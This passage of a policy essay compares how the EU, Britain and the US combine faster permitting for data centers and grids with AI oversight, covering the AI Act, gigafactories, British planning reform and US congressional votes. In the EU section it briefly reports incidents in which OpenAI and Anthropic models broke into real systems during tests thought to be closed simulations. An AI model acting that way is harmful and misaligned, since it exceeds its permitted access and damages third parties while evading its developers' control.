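Published standards would help against all three groups. A new lab could learn what the agency wants without hiring a former official, a judge could check a refusal against the standards, and a publisher or union couldn't add a demand halfway through a review. The leading labs would still have a lot of influence over the standards, because they know the most about testing frontier models. The agency could limit this by publishing the labs' advice and letting smaller developers and outside researchers respond to it before the standards take effect.

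The evidence from 2026 points more to capture by officials than by incumbents or outside groups. Altman's and Anthropic's requests for regulation have not yet produced a federal license that keeps smaller companies out, and outside groups have no formal part in model reviews. But officials have already held back leading models under rules that the public can't read, and a federal judge has found that the government punished one of the developers for its views. Congress could reduce this risk without creating a license, by requiring the administration to publish its standards and explain each restriction to a court.

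## How the European Union and Britain combine faster building with AI rules

European legislators have put into law much of what the US government handles informally. The European Union (EU) is trying to speed up permits for data centers and power lines while enforcing the AI Act, a 2024 law that sets duties for developers of the most capable models. Britain has reformed its planning law and tests frontier models, but only when developers agree. Neither requires a license to train or release a model, so Europe is a better test of combining faster building with AI rules in general than of combining it with licensing.

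### Draghi's diagnosis

The EU's building plans draw heavily on a 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank. Draghi found that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European, and that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. In the slowest member states, approving an onshore wind farm could take nine years. He called for an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year.

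Much of this resembles Klein and Thompson's argument, but Draghi worries more than they do about a market split among 27 countries. He also recommended a law to expand cloud and AI computing, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

People who blame AI rules for Europe's weakness often cite Draghi, whose report counted about 100 technology laws and 270 regulators. In a speech a year later, he said the AI Act's first rules had taken effect without major complications. He wanted a pause for the next stage, which covers fairly ordinary uses of AI that the Act calls "high-risk", such as screening job applicants or running critical infrastructure. He did not ask for a pause in the duties on frontier developers.

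### One permit for a whole zone

In June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law Draghi had recommended. The Commission wants to triple data center capacity within five to seven years, which would require about €200 billion, mostly from private investors, according to Jones Day's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives with New Energy Obligations* (2026).

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would require any country where companies are building data centers to designate at least one "acceleration zone" within six months of the law taking effect. Officials would do the planning and environmental assessments for the whole zone in advance, then issue a single baseline permit. A company building there would need further permits only for what the baseline permit didn't cover, and officials would have at most 12 months to finish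 the permitting.

This resembles Ball's plan to certify AI developers instead of models, because officials do the hard review once and each later project needs less review. It has a similar weakness, since nobody can fully assess a building that no company has designed yet. The baseline excludes permits specific to one installation, so gas turbines like those at Southaven would probably still need their own permits.

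The 12-month limit starts only when an application is complete, so officials could delay a project by asking for more documents. The article that sets the limit specifies no consequence for missing it.

The bill also creates a new approval for cloud companies that want to sell to public bodies. They would have to show how independent they are from foreign governments, and most would need official recognition. A national authority would have 60 days to assess each application, and other member states would then have another 60 to object. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that critics, mostly from outside the EU, call the bill discriminatory. An abundance supporter might dislike the new approval because, like an occupational license, it could protect local companies from competitors.

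The bill would give residents little new power. It would give developers a single office to help with permits, and that office may inform the public "with the aim of increasing public acceptance". Salvatore d'Ambrosio, whose argument the newsletter AI Policy Bulletin (2026) summarizes, wants amendments that give towns a voice, a share of the benefits and commitments they can enforce. According to the newsletter, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. If d'Ambrosio is right, a slightly slower process that wins residents' consent could lead to more building.

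The same bill would commit public computing time to European frontier AI projects that involve at least three countries. None of the selection criteria concerns safety. President Biden's order on federal sites tied similar help to an evaluation of the models' risks. The EU needs such a condition less, because the AI Act already applies to any model the projects put on the market.

### Power lines and permits

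A data center also needs a grid connection. On November 18, 2026, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed on faster permits for renewable energy, storage and grids. Countries could give these projects "overriding public interest" status, which helps the projects win against competing claims, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU deal simplifies energy permits but raises security and heritage concerns* (2026).

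The headline of Joule Post's *EU Renewable Energy Permitting Deal Cuts Waits* (2026) describes a drop from nine years to three months, but it compares the longest waits for any renewable project with the new limit for solar equipment, one of the easiest things to approve. Permits for grid connections would also have a three-month limit. Transmission projects now take about ten years, and permitting accounts for more than half of that.

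Countries may count an official's silence as approval, but only for intermediate steps, so a project would still need an explicit final decision. This is a sensible compromise because an overworked office couldn't block a line by ignoring one form.

Most of the building program is not yet law:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Under negotiation | Countries designate zones within six months of the law taking effect |
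| Permits for renewables and grids | Provisional deal on November 18 | Formal adoption, then 18 months to change national laws |
| Cross-border grids | Provisional deal on December 2 | Formal adoption |
| AI gigafactories | First bidding deadline passed on December 3 | Remaining bids due February 4, 2027 |

The Council of the EU's *Grids package* (2026) announced the deal on cross-border grids. Even if the EU formally adopts the permitting deal early in 2027, some countries may not apply it until the second half of 2028.

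### Gigafactories without much public money

The AI gigafactories, which are very large computing sites, are the most ambitious part of the plan. In July 2026 the EU opened bidding for up to seven of them. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes four medium sites with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000 each. Public bodies would buy computing time there, giving private investors a guaranteed customer. Eighteen member states have joined the purchasing agreement, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*.

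The advertised investment is €30 billion, but the EU has committed only about €1 billion and expects member states to match it. Industry would pay for most of the rest. The chips would still be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The full €30 billion is roughly 4% of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend.

The organizers then had to postpone one of the deadlines. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) attributes the delay to member states needing more time to finish their budget procedures, not to any AI rule.

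If companies do build the sites, the EU's building policy will create work for its AI regulators. By the earlier estimate, a site with 100,000 H100 chips could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days and cross the AI Act's lower threshold of 10^25 in three.

### Duties for frontier developers, but no license

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained above that threshold carries "systemic risk", meaning risk of harm on a large scale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers it has in mind, including chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. A developer of such a model must:

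1. notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will meet the threshold
2. test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds
3. report serious incidents without undue delay
4. protect the model against theft and hacking.

Most of the large developers have also signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply. Under the code, a developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days.

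The developer can release the model without waiting for an answer, so the AI Act stops short of licensing.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict the model or take it off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, so a fine based on that year could exceed $1 billion, nearly twice the estimated cost to Anthropic of a 30-day wait.

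The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the Commission prefers "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and reserves its new powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

A pro-building reader should find this fairly easy to accept, because the duties are public, a company can plan for them and challenge a fine in court, and nobody has to wait for approval. People who want licensing will see the lack of prior approval as the main flaw. If a developer underestimates a danger, the Commission may learn of it only after the model is on sale. The Commission's AI Office, which must then act, has 140 staff, about 40 of whom work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

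### The first investigations

By early September, the Commission had asked several developers, which it didn't name, about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, in the first reported use of its powers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

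The summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models then became the first hard case. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the European Commission documents, but the Commission found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On October 9 the Commission held a special meeting of its scientific advisers about loss-of-control incidents.

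Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would say only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The American government took Fable 5 off the market three days after launch, under unpublished rules. The EU has published its rules, but four months after its powers began it had not opened a formal case. The European procedure is fairer to the developer, but it would have been little use in an emergency if the Commission had followed it at that pace. The law lets the Commission move faster, though there is no public example of it doing so.

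### Whether the research exemption covers a break-in

The investigations may fail because the AI Act exempts research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers the break-ins, since they happened during tests.

The Commission has at least three possible answers. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A developer must also assess and reduce the risks of a model it sells. These include any tendency to attack real systems, wherever the developer discovers it.

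The exemption also ends once a model is on the market. If Anthropic or OpenAI was testing a model that customers could already use, the company would have a harder time relying on the exemption, so the dates of each test and release could decide the case.

The weakest answer relies on an exception under which the AI Act covers "testing in real world conditions". The law defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. The models did reach the real world, but the developers thought they were running closed simulations, and a court might not accept that an accident turned a simulation into real-world testing.

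Without the exemption, a university could face the AI Act's duties for an experiment that never leaves the laboratory, and a developer might test less. But a law that applies only from the point of sale, like a license to release, takes effect too late to prevent damage done during tests. If the Commission loses, the EU could keep the exemption for small models and require secure test environments for models above the compute threshold.

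Developers still have to obey other laws during research, including laws against hacking. But those laws mostly punish people who intend to break in, and nobody at either company seems to have intended to.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's technology laws. The part on AI has since become law. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2, 2028. It also extended some relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones, and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in supervising systems whose provider also makes the underlying model.

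The duties for frontier developers stayed as they were, and so did the date on which the Commission could begin to enforce them.

The delay gave Draghi most of what he had asked for. Supporters of lighter rules can still object that it only postpones the burden, and that companies that had prepared for August 2026 wasted some of their effort. People who want stricter rules complain that the rules against catastrophes that may never happen went ahead on time, while protection was delayed for job applicants whom faulty software is already rejecting.

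The EU's choice resembles Salib's preference for narrow laws against disasters. It is also mixed evidence for the worry that requirements only accumulate. Legislators postponed a large set of rules before most companies had to follow them, but in the same law they banned AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or of people without their consent.

### Britain makes it harder to stop a project

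Britain left the EU in 2020 and has its own laws on building and AI. Its Planning and Infrastructure Act became law in December 2025 and mainly covers England.

The act removes developers' duty to consult the public and various official bodies before applying to build a major project. Preparing an application took an average of 27 months by 2021, up from 14 in 2013. The government expects the change to save up to a year. Developers will still consult people to learn what objections to expect, but opponents will have less chance to argue in court that the consultation was inadequate.

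The act also limits lawsuits. Opponents of a major project used to have up to three attempts to persuade a judge to hear their case. The act removes the first, which was decided on written papers, and allows no further attempt if the judge at the hearing finds the case totally without merit. These limits are narrower than those in the American act of 2026. A British court that finds a serious legal error can still cancel the approval.

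The biggest change concerns wildlife. The builders of High Speed 2, a new railway, are spending more than £100 million on a structure to protect bats from trains. Under the new act, a developer can in some cases pay a levy instead of designing its own protection. Natural England, a government agency, uses the money to restore habitat under a plan for the wider area. Conservation groups feared that developers would pay to destroy irreplaceable places, such as ancient woodland, and ministers tightened the test that each plan must pass.

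Pro-building critics think the act does too little. In most of England, councils still decide case by case, and may refuse a building even if it fits the local plan. California's SB 35 took that choice away for many apartment projects. A new apartment tower in England also still needs approval from the Building Safety Regulator.

In Britain, developers of large data centers can ask ministers to move an application from the local council to the national system for major infrastructure. The government has also chosen several AI Growth Zones, starting with Culham in Oxfordshire in January 2025, where it promises faster planning and better access to the grid. It generally looks for sites that could have at least 500 megawatts of power by 2030.

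From April 2027, data centers in some zones in northern Britain are due to get cheaper electricity, with a discount of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland. Scottish wind farms often have to shut down because there aren't enough lines to carry their power south, so nearby data centers can use electricity that would otherwise be wasted. Congress, by contrast, wants data centers to pay more toward the grid. Both policies are meant to make companies face the real cost of their location, although British households might reasonably ask why only data centers get the discount.

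### Britain's missing AI bill

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than two years later, the government has not introduced a bill.

Britain still relies on the AI Security Institute's voluntary tests. Supporters say developers share more with a helpful tester than they would with a regulator that could punish them. That is plausible, but the cooperation depends on companies still finding it worthwhile.

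Governments can also negotiate building and oversight together. Britain's July 2025 agreement with OpenAI covers both possible investment in data centers and sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute. A government that wants a company's money may hesitate to regulate it. But investment could also make regulation easier, since a company that has spent billions in a country can't easily leave when the government introduces new rules.

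On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A parliamentary committee had called for a British bill in September, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles first.

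This order makes some sense for Britain, which gets its most capable models mostly from American companies. British rules that differed from everyone else's might only persuade developers to launch elsewhere first. But the G20 includes both the United States and China, and a text that both will sign may commit them to very little. Britain could meanwhile pass a short law requiring developers to give the institute access to their models and report serious incidents. The EU already requires developers to report incidents and can demand access to their models, so the British law would add little work for companies that sell in both places.

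### What holds European AI back

Most of the evidence suggests that the main obstacles to European AI are older than its AI rules. If the rules were the main obstacle, enforcing the AI Act would largely cancel the benefit of building data centers faster.

European cloud providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, according to the European Commission. The Commission didn't propose the AI Act until 2021, and the Act's duties on frontier models began in August 2025. Google bought DeepMind, Britain's leading AI lab, in 2014. Investors may have worried about the AI Act before it took effect, but not as early as 2014 or 2017.

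American companies must also obey the AI Act when they sell in Europe, so the Act can't easily explain why they beat European companies there. European rules do burden European startups more, though, because a larger share of their customers are in Europe.

Britain is a useful comparison because it has no AI Act. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* puts private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain. Per person, that is about $320 against $65. Britain shares the EU's high electricity prices and shortage of large investors, and staying outside the AI Act did not bring its investment close to the American level. But Britain kept Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, so the comparison can't show that European technology rules as a whole don't reduce investment.

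The evidence against the GDPR is better. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, studied customers of a large cloud company. After the law took effect, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than comparable American firms. The researchers estimate that the law had the same effect as a 20% increase in the cost of data. Some of that reduction was intended, since people wanted companies to keep less information about them, but it must have made some AI products harder to build.

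EU customers have also sometimes waited longer for new products. Anthropic launched its Claude app in the EU in May 2024, ten months after launching it in Britain. The AI Act was not yet in force, so its requirements can't have directly caused the delay.

Raising capital is a larger problem. Draghi's report found that EU investors raised 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for US investors. Frontier AI developers need far more money than most startups do, and the gigafactory tender shows that this money is hard to find even when governments are customers.

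Waiting for a grid connection is a bigger problem for AI data centres than expensive electricity. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips would use about 140 megawatts, at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier. If electricity cost €50 more per megawatt-hour than in America, the site would pay an extra €61 million a year. At the average cost implied by the tender, €50,000 per chip, the site would cost €5 billion, or €1 billion a year over five years, so the extra electricity cost would add about 6%. A company could tolerate that increase, but not a wait of several years for a connection while its rivals train new models.

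The EU's divided market also does some damage. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that barriers between EU countries act like a tariff of about 45% on goods and 110% on services. Economists dispute the method, which treats any unexplained shortfall in trade as a barrier, and the true figures may be much lower. Still, a startup that wants customers across the EU has to deal with many languages, tax systems and company laws in addition to the AI Act.

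The Commission's list of obstacles to new data centers includes slow permits, financing, and scarce energy and land, according to CADE's *EU proposes Cloud and AI Development Act to boost tech sovereignty*. The Commission also wrote the AI Act, so it was unlikely to list the Act as an obstacle, but its list fits the evidence from Britain and the gigafactory tender. Repealing the frontier duties would do very little to help Europe produce a lab like OpenAI or Anthropic, though a small company selling hiring software might gain a good deal from fewer AI rules.

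## Which politicians, voters and donors support both in the United States

In Washington, different people usually push for faster permits and for AI rules, and several sponsors of strict AI bills voted against the 2026 permitting act. In Europe, the European Commission proposed both the faster permits and the AI rules.

Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in the House, is an exception. In *Why I Voted for BAAJA*, Liccardo (2026) defends faster permits and names misaligned AI, climate change and cyberattacks as catastrophic threats on which Congress needs to legislate. But he doesn't say what an AI law should require, and he doesn't mention licensing.

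| | Wants binding AI oversight | Wants lighter AI rules, or has no clear position |
|---|---|---|
| For faster building | **Scott Wiener**: wrote California's SB 35, SB 79 and SB 53. **Sam Liccardo**: voted for the permitting act and wants a law on misaligned AI. **Anthropic**: has asked for faster energy permits and for government power to block dangerous releases | **Ted Cruz**: voted for the act and tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. **The Abundance Institute**: wants shorter environmental reviews and "permissionless" AI rules |
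| Against the act, or for new limits on data centers | **Bernie Sanders**: voted no and wants a moratorium until Congress requires approval of AI products. **Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal**: voted no and sponsored mandatory testing. **Ted Lieu**: voted no and sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. **Ro Khanna**: wants a licensing agency and a local veto over data centers | Many residents who are fighting a data center over electricity bills, water or noise |

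The table is rough, because a vote against one 490-page bill doesn't always mean opposition to building. Some senators who voted no say they support permitting reform. President Trump is also hard to place. He signed the permitting act, and his administration has held back AI models, but it hasn't published the framework it used to do so.

### How the Senate majority shrank

Support for the permitting act fell as the final vote approached. Seventy-three senators voted to end debate on November 9, and 70 did so a week later (Johansson, 2026, *Senate Permitting Bill*). Only 62 voted to pass the act on November 19.

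The 62 senators who voted for the bill were 47 Republicans, 14 Democrats and Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats, according to Bommarito Consulting's *BAAJA Passes the Senate, 62–33* (2026). Ending debate takes 60 votes, and Republicans held only 53 seats, so they needed at least seven other senators. Final passage takes only a simple majority, so a senator could help the bill by voting to end debate and still vote against it on final passage.

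Six Democrats voted to end debate on November 16 and against the bill three days later: Richard Blumenthal, Kirsten Gillibrand, Andy Kim, Jon Ossoff, Jeanne Shaheen and Raphael Warnock. Bommarito Consulting cautions that the votes alone don't show why they switched.

Three senators explained their votes, and none gave dangerous AI models as a main reason. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, said changes to historic preservation law would undermine tribal sovereignty. Warnock wanted stronger protection for air and water and more local say over data centers. Hawley said the bill could let companies take farmers' land and complained that the Senate had refused to vote on his amendments. He and Mike Rounds of South Dakota were the only Republicans to vote no.

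The act also split the Democratic leadership. Senate leader Chuck Schumer voted for it, while the party's House leaders voted against it. They said the bill "guts the National Environmental Policy Act" and eliminates judicial review, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*.

### Which House Democrats voted yes

The House passed the act 249–176, with 46 Democrats voting for it and 165 against, while 11 Republicans opposed it. Opponents would have needed to change 37 votes to defeat it. Republicans could not have passed it without some Democratic help.

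*The BAAJA Democrats* (Dunham 2026) compares the members who provided that help. Dunham's law firm works for clean energy companies, most of which wanted the bill, but the counts come from the roll call and caucus lists.

| House Democrats | Voted yes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Dogs, a moderate caucus | 9 of 11 | 82% |
| Members from districts Trump won in 2024 | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| Problem Solvers, a bipartisan caucus | 17 of 23 | 74% |
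| Build America Caucus, a pro-building group | 13 of 22 | 59% |
| All Democrats who voted | 46 of 211 | 22% |
| Progressive Caucus | 7 of 97 | 7% |
| Members from the 12 districts with the largest Native American shares | 1 of 12 | 8% |

The groups overlap, so the table can't show whether moderate politics or a competitive district mattered more. Democrats under 65 were also more likely to vote yes than those 65 and older (28% compared with 9%). The Democrats who voted yes generally had strong environmental records, with a median lifetime score of 95 out of 100 from the League of Conservation Voters, which grades members of Congress on environmental votes.

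The Build America Caucus is the most useful group for judging how strong the abundance movement is in Congress, because its members had publicly joined the pro-building side. Nine of its 22 Democrats did not vote for the largest permitting reform in decades. Some of them may have liked the policy but distrusted the administration that would carry it out.

An earlier procedural vote was much closer. The House had to adopt a rule for debating the bill, and Democrats usually vote against the other party's rules. More Than Just Parks' *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)* reports that the rule passed 213–210, with Jared Golden of Maine the only Democrat in favor. Four Democrats and six Republicans didn't vote. If those four Democrats had voted no and the six Republicans had still not voted, the rule would have failed by one vote.

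Without a rule, supporters could have tried a faster procedure that requires two-thirds of the votes. Of the 425 members who later voted on the bill, 249 supported it, fewer than the 284 needed for two-thirds. The act had a comfortable majority, but it still needed Republican leaders willing to bring it to the floor.

### Solar companies and unions part from their allies

Renewable energy companies and environmental groups have often worked together for subsidies and climate laws. They disagreed about this bill because a law that makes solar farms easier to build can also make gas pipelines easier to build.

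The American Clean Power Association, which represents renewable energy companies, praised the act, while the League of Conservation Voters lobbied against it. *Why green groups won't endorse the Senate permitting deal* (Boudreau, 2026) describes the power line changes as a clear win for clean energy, but reports that environmental groups expected the protections for existing permits to favor fossil fuels. Friends of the Earth's *Resources Opposing Senate Permitting Reform Bill BAAJA* (2026) warns that the bill could support an unprecedented number of new gas plants for AI data centers.

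Liccardo makes the environmental case for voting yes. He cites a Stanford study in which opponents had challenged two-thirds of solar projects in court under NEPA, compared with 38% of wind projects and 31% of transmission projects. The study covers large projects, so the rate for all solar farms is surely much lower. He also points out that renewables and batteries make up about 85% of the generating capacity waiting to connect to the grid.

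The savings for households look small. Liccardo cites estimates that the act will cut consumers' electricity bills by nearly $2 billion a year, which is about $15 per American household. The larger benefit might be avoiding future increases, but that depends on how much data centers and other customers pay.

Unions split mainly according to the work their members do. Construction workers stand to gain jobs from more building, and the building trades strongly supported the permitting bill. However, Heatmap News' *The Crucial Hardhat Union That Has Yet to Endorse the Permitting Bill* (2026) reports that the electrical workers' union had not been persuaded to endorse it by October 7.

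Unions representing dockworkers, flight attendants, nurses and teachers opposed BAAJA, according to *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026). The dockworkers' union said it wanted efficient permitting but objected to shorter reviews, less public participation and data centers on public land. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, counted "the AI lobby" among the bill's biggest supporters. Johnson, who opposed the bill, also says more data centers will threaten millions of jobs.

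A coalition for both faster building and AI oversight would have trouble keeping all these unions. Construction workers might accept a license for AI models as long as it didn't stop work on data centers. A union that fears automation may want fewer data centers even if the models they run are safe.

### Both sides campaigned against data centers

Charging data centers for power let Democrats support more building without appearing to help technology companies. Dunham finds that supporters' statements emphasized lower bills, clean energy and making data centers pay. News coverage sometimes helped them. *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026) listed the bill's early opponents under a headline that made their vote sound like a favor to the industry.

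One campaign against the act called it a "dirty data center deal" and recorded every representative's position on its website, No Dirty Data Center Deal's *BAAJA House Tracker*. Both sides assumed that voters disliked data centers, which had been an issue in races and ballot measures across the country that autumn.

The act also included Liccardo's proposal to give communities free technical advice when they negotiate with data center developers, which he lists among his reasons for voting yes. The proposal didn't satisfy Warnock, who voted no partly because he wanted more local input on data centers. Nobody can say how many votes the charge on data centers won. It probably helped some Democrats explain a yes vote at home, though the bill lost 11 supporters in the Senate between November 9 and final passage.

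### The same lawmakers on AI oversight

Senators' votes on building are weak evidence of whether they want states to regulate AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, helped lead that effort. Blackburn later voted for the permitting act, and Cantwell voted against advancing it.

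That result overstates the Senate's support for state AI laws. Cruz had championed the moratorium but voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Some senators objected to the moratorium because it offered nothing in place of the state laws, and they might support a federal law that overrode those laws but set its own rules.

The strictest proposals for federal oversight come mostly from people who opposed the permitting act. Hawley and Blumenthal, who wrote the bill for mandatory testing, voted against the act, as did Sanders and Lieu. Members who voted for it have generally backed milder measures. Ted Budd, a Republican, for example, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing its findings where possible.

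Schumer led a bipartisan group on AI with Martin Heinrich, Todd Young and Rounds. Their 2024 roadmap called for $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research, but left most decisions about regulation to Senate committees. All but Rounds voted for the permitting act. Their record looks more like support for building and government capacity than for licensing.

Outside audits may be more likely than a license to attract members of Congress from both parties. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the FRONTIER Act with the Democrat Lori Trahan, also chairs the House Republican Policy Committee, according to *Roll Call 332* (Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). His bill would not create a new permit, which makes it easier for pro-building Republicans to support.

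### Wiener's win and Bores's defeat

The 2026 elections tested whether supporting AI rules would help or hurt candidates. Wiener won his seat in November, helped by more than $3 million from a group that got a substantial part of its money from Anthropic. Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat.

Leading the Future, a political committee that wants one light set of national AI rules, named Bores as its first target in November 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it said it had raised $125 million in 2025. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the group's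 work.

Money may not have decided both races. Wiener had represented San Francisco in the state senate for years and was already well known for his housing laws. Some of the advertising against Bores attacked his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for immigration authorities, instead of his AI bill. Leading the Future would have had less reason to change the subject if it thought that regulating AI was unpopular with Democratic voters in Manhattan.

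Wiener's victory suggests that a candidate can hold both positions and win. It is weaker evidence that voters elected him because he held both. San Francisco has unusually high rents and many AI workers, and a candidate in a district with cheap housing and a disputed data center would face voters with different concerns.

Senators who may run for president are also divided. According to a list by Sahil Kapur of NBC News, reproduced by More Than Just Parks, Democrats Ruben Gallego, Elissa Slotkin and Amy Klobuchar voted for the permitting act, while Cory Booker, Mark Kelly, Ossoff and Warnock voted against it. Among Republicans, Cruz voted for it and Hawley voted against it. Cruz and Hawley also disagree about AI oversight, so a primary between them would give voters a choice on both issues, but neither supports both faster building and strict AI rules.

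### What voters say about AI rules and data centers

Americans tell pollsters that they want AI rules, though the questions rarely describe a license. When Gallup asked in spring 2025 which should take priority, 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

The question mentioned a tradeoff, which makes the result more convincing than support for "AI safety" alone. But it combined safety with data security, so someone worried about stolen medical records would give the same answer as someone worried about engineered viruses. It also didn't cover who should make the rules, or whether a company should have to wait for permission.

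The Pew Research Center asked a different question in 2024, about whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent said not far enough and 21% said too far. Someone who answered "not far enough" could still want nothing stronger than a label on AI-generated pictures.

A Heatmap poll from late summer 2025 found that 44% of Americans would welcome a data center near their home and 42% would oppose one. Candidates from both parties have since attacked data centers in the midterm campaign, so opposition may well have grown.

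People can also want the country to build more electricity and computing power but oppose a data center near their homes, as often happens with housing, so a question about a nearby data center doesn't measure support for national building. To find out who supports both policies, a pollster would have to ask the same people about faster permits for power lines and government approval of AI models, and tell them how long each approval might take.

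### Donors who pay for both

Support for both is clearer among some donors than among voters. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is one of the largest funders of AI safety research. It also funded pro-housing groups before the abundance movement had a name, and in March 2025 it announced a fund of at least $120 million for work on abundance and economic growth. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

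These donors see both causes as ways to do a lot of good per dollar. Restrictive zoning keeps many people out of productive cities, and an AI catastrophe could kill a great many people, so a funder who compares causes by this measure could easily support both. This reasoning is similar to the argument from harm prevented per month of delay, and it doesn't require believing that government approval is good or bad in general.

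Critics think the technology industry is paying for the policies it wants. In a letter, Nelson accuses technology and fossil fuel executives of writing the agenda, and Liccardo says people on social media accused the bill's supporters of "moneyed manipulation". He responds that he hasn't taken money from the fossil fuel industry in more than a decade. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which needs data centers and could benefit if AI rules burdened its rivals more than itself.

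This complaint has some merit when applied to Anthropic's own spending, since the company would profit from faster energy permits and wants to influence how governments regulate it. It applies less to philanthropic support for zoning reform, which began years before Anthropic existed. Industry money also funds both sides of the AI debate, since Leading the Future and Public First Action both depend on people or companies with a stake in AI but want different laws.

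Outsiders have trouble measuring how much money influenced the permitting act. *BAAJA vote count*, from the pro-building website Abundance Donors, tracks funders on both sides. Zack Rosen, a co-founder of the housing group California YIMBY, created it with Anthropic's model Claude. It counts each organization's revenue for a full year and each funder's grants to groups that took a side. According to the site, the totals are incomplete and don't show spending on the bill itself. For example, a foundation that gave $5 million for river conservation to an environmental group that opposed the act would look like a major opponent of permitting reform.

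### What the new Congress changes

Politicians have started to combine opposition to data centers with support for AI rules, but the groups behind them have done so less. Sanders and Khanna connect the two causes directly, and Hawley supports both in separate bills. Environmental groups mostly talk about gas plants, clean water and public participation. Tribal governments want agencies to consult them, and farmers want to keep their land. Congress could meet these groups' demands without requiring AI companies to test their models.

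Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which makes another large permitting bill less likely. House Democratic leaders who voted against the act will decide what reaches the floor. Blum reports that observers had expected any permitting reform to be harder to enact under Democratic control, which gave supporters a reason to pass a bill they considered flawed.

Repealing the act would also be difficult because Trump could veto a repeal. Liccardo expects Democrats to try to restore some protections by amending spending bills, which Congress has to pass each year. In *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, Geman (2026) expects new lobbying over power line planning and what data centers pay for grid services, while Senator Sheldon Whitehouse and other Democrats promise close oversight of how agencies carry out the law.

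AI oversight may get more attention in the new Congress, but its supporters have lost a possible trade. Before December, Democrats could have offered Republicans faster permits in return for binding AI rules. The permitting act has since given builders much of what they wanted, without any conditions on AI models. Democrats could still bargain over spending or further help for the grid, but neither is as valuable to builders as the act was.

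An AI bill will probably need Trump's signature and some Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Hawley is an obvious partner for Democrats who want mandatory testing, and Obernolte for those who would accept audits. A bill written with Hawley could easily include new limits on data centers, and Democrats such as Liccardo and Wiener would then have to decide whether stronger AI oversight was worth slower building.
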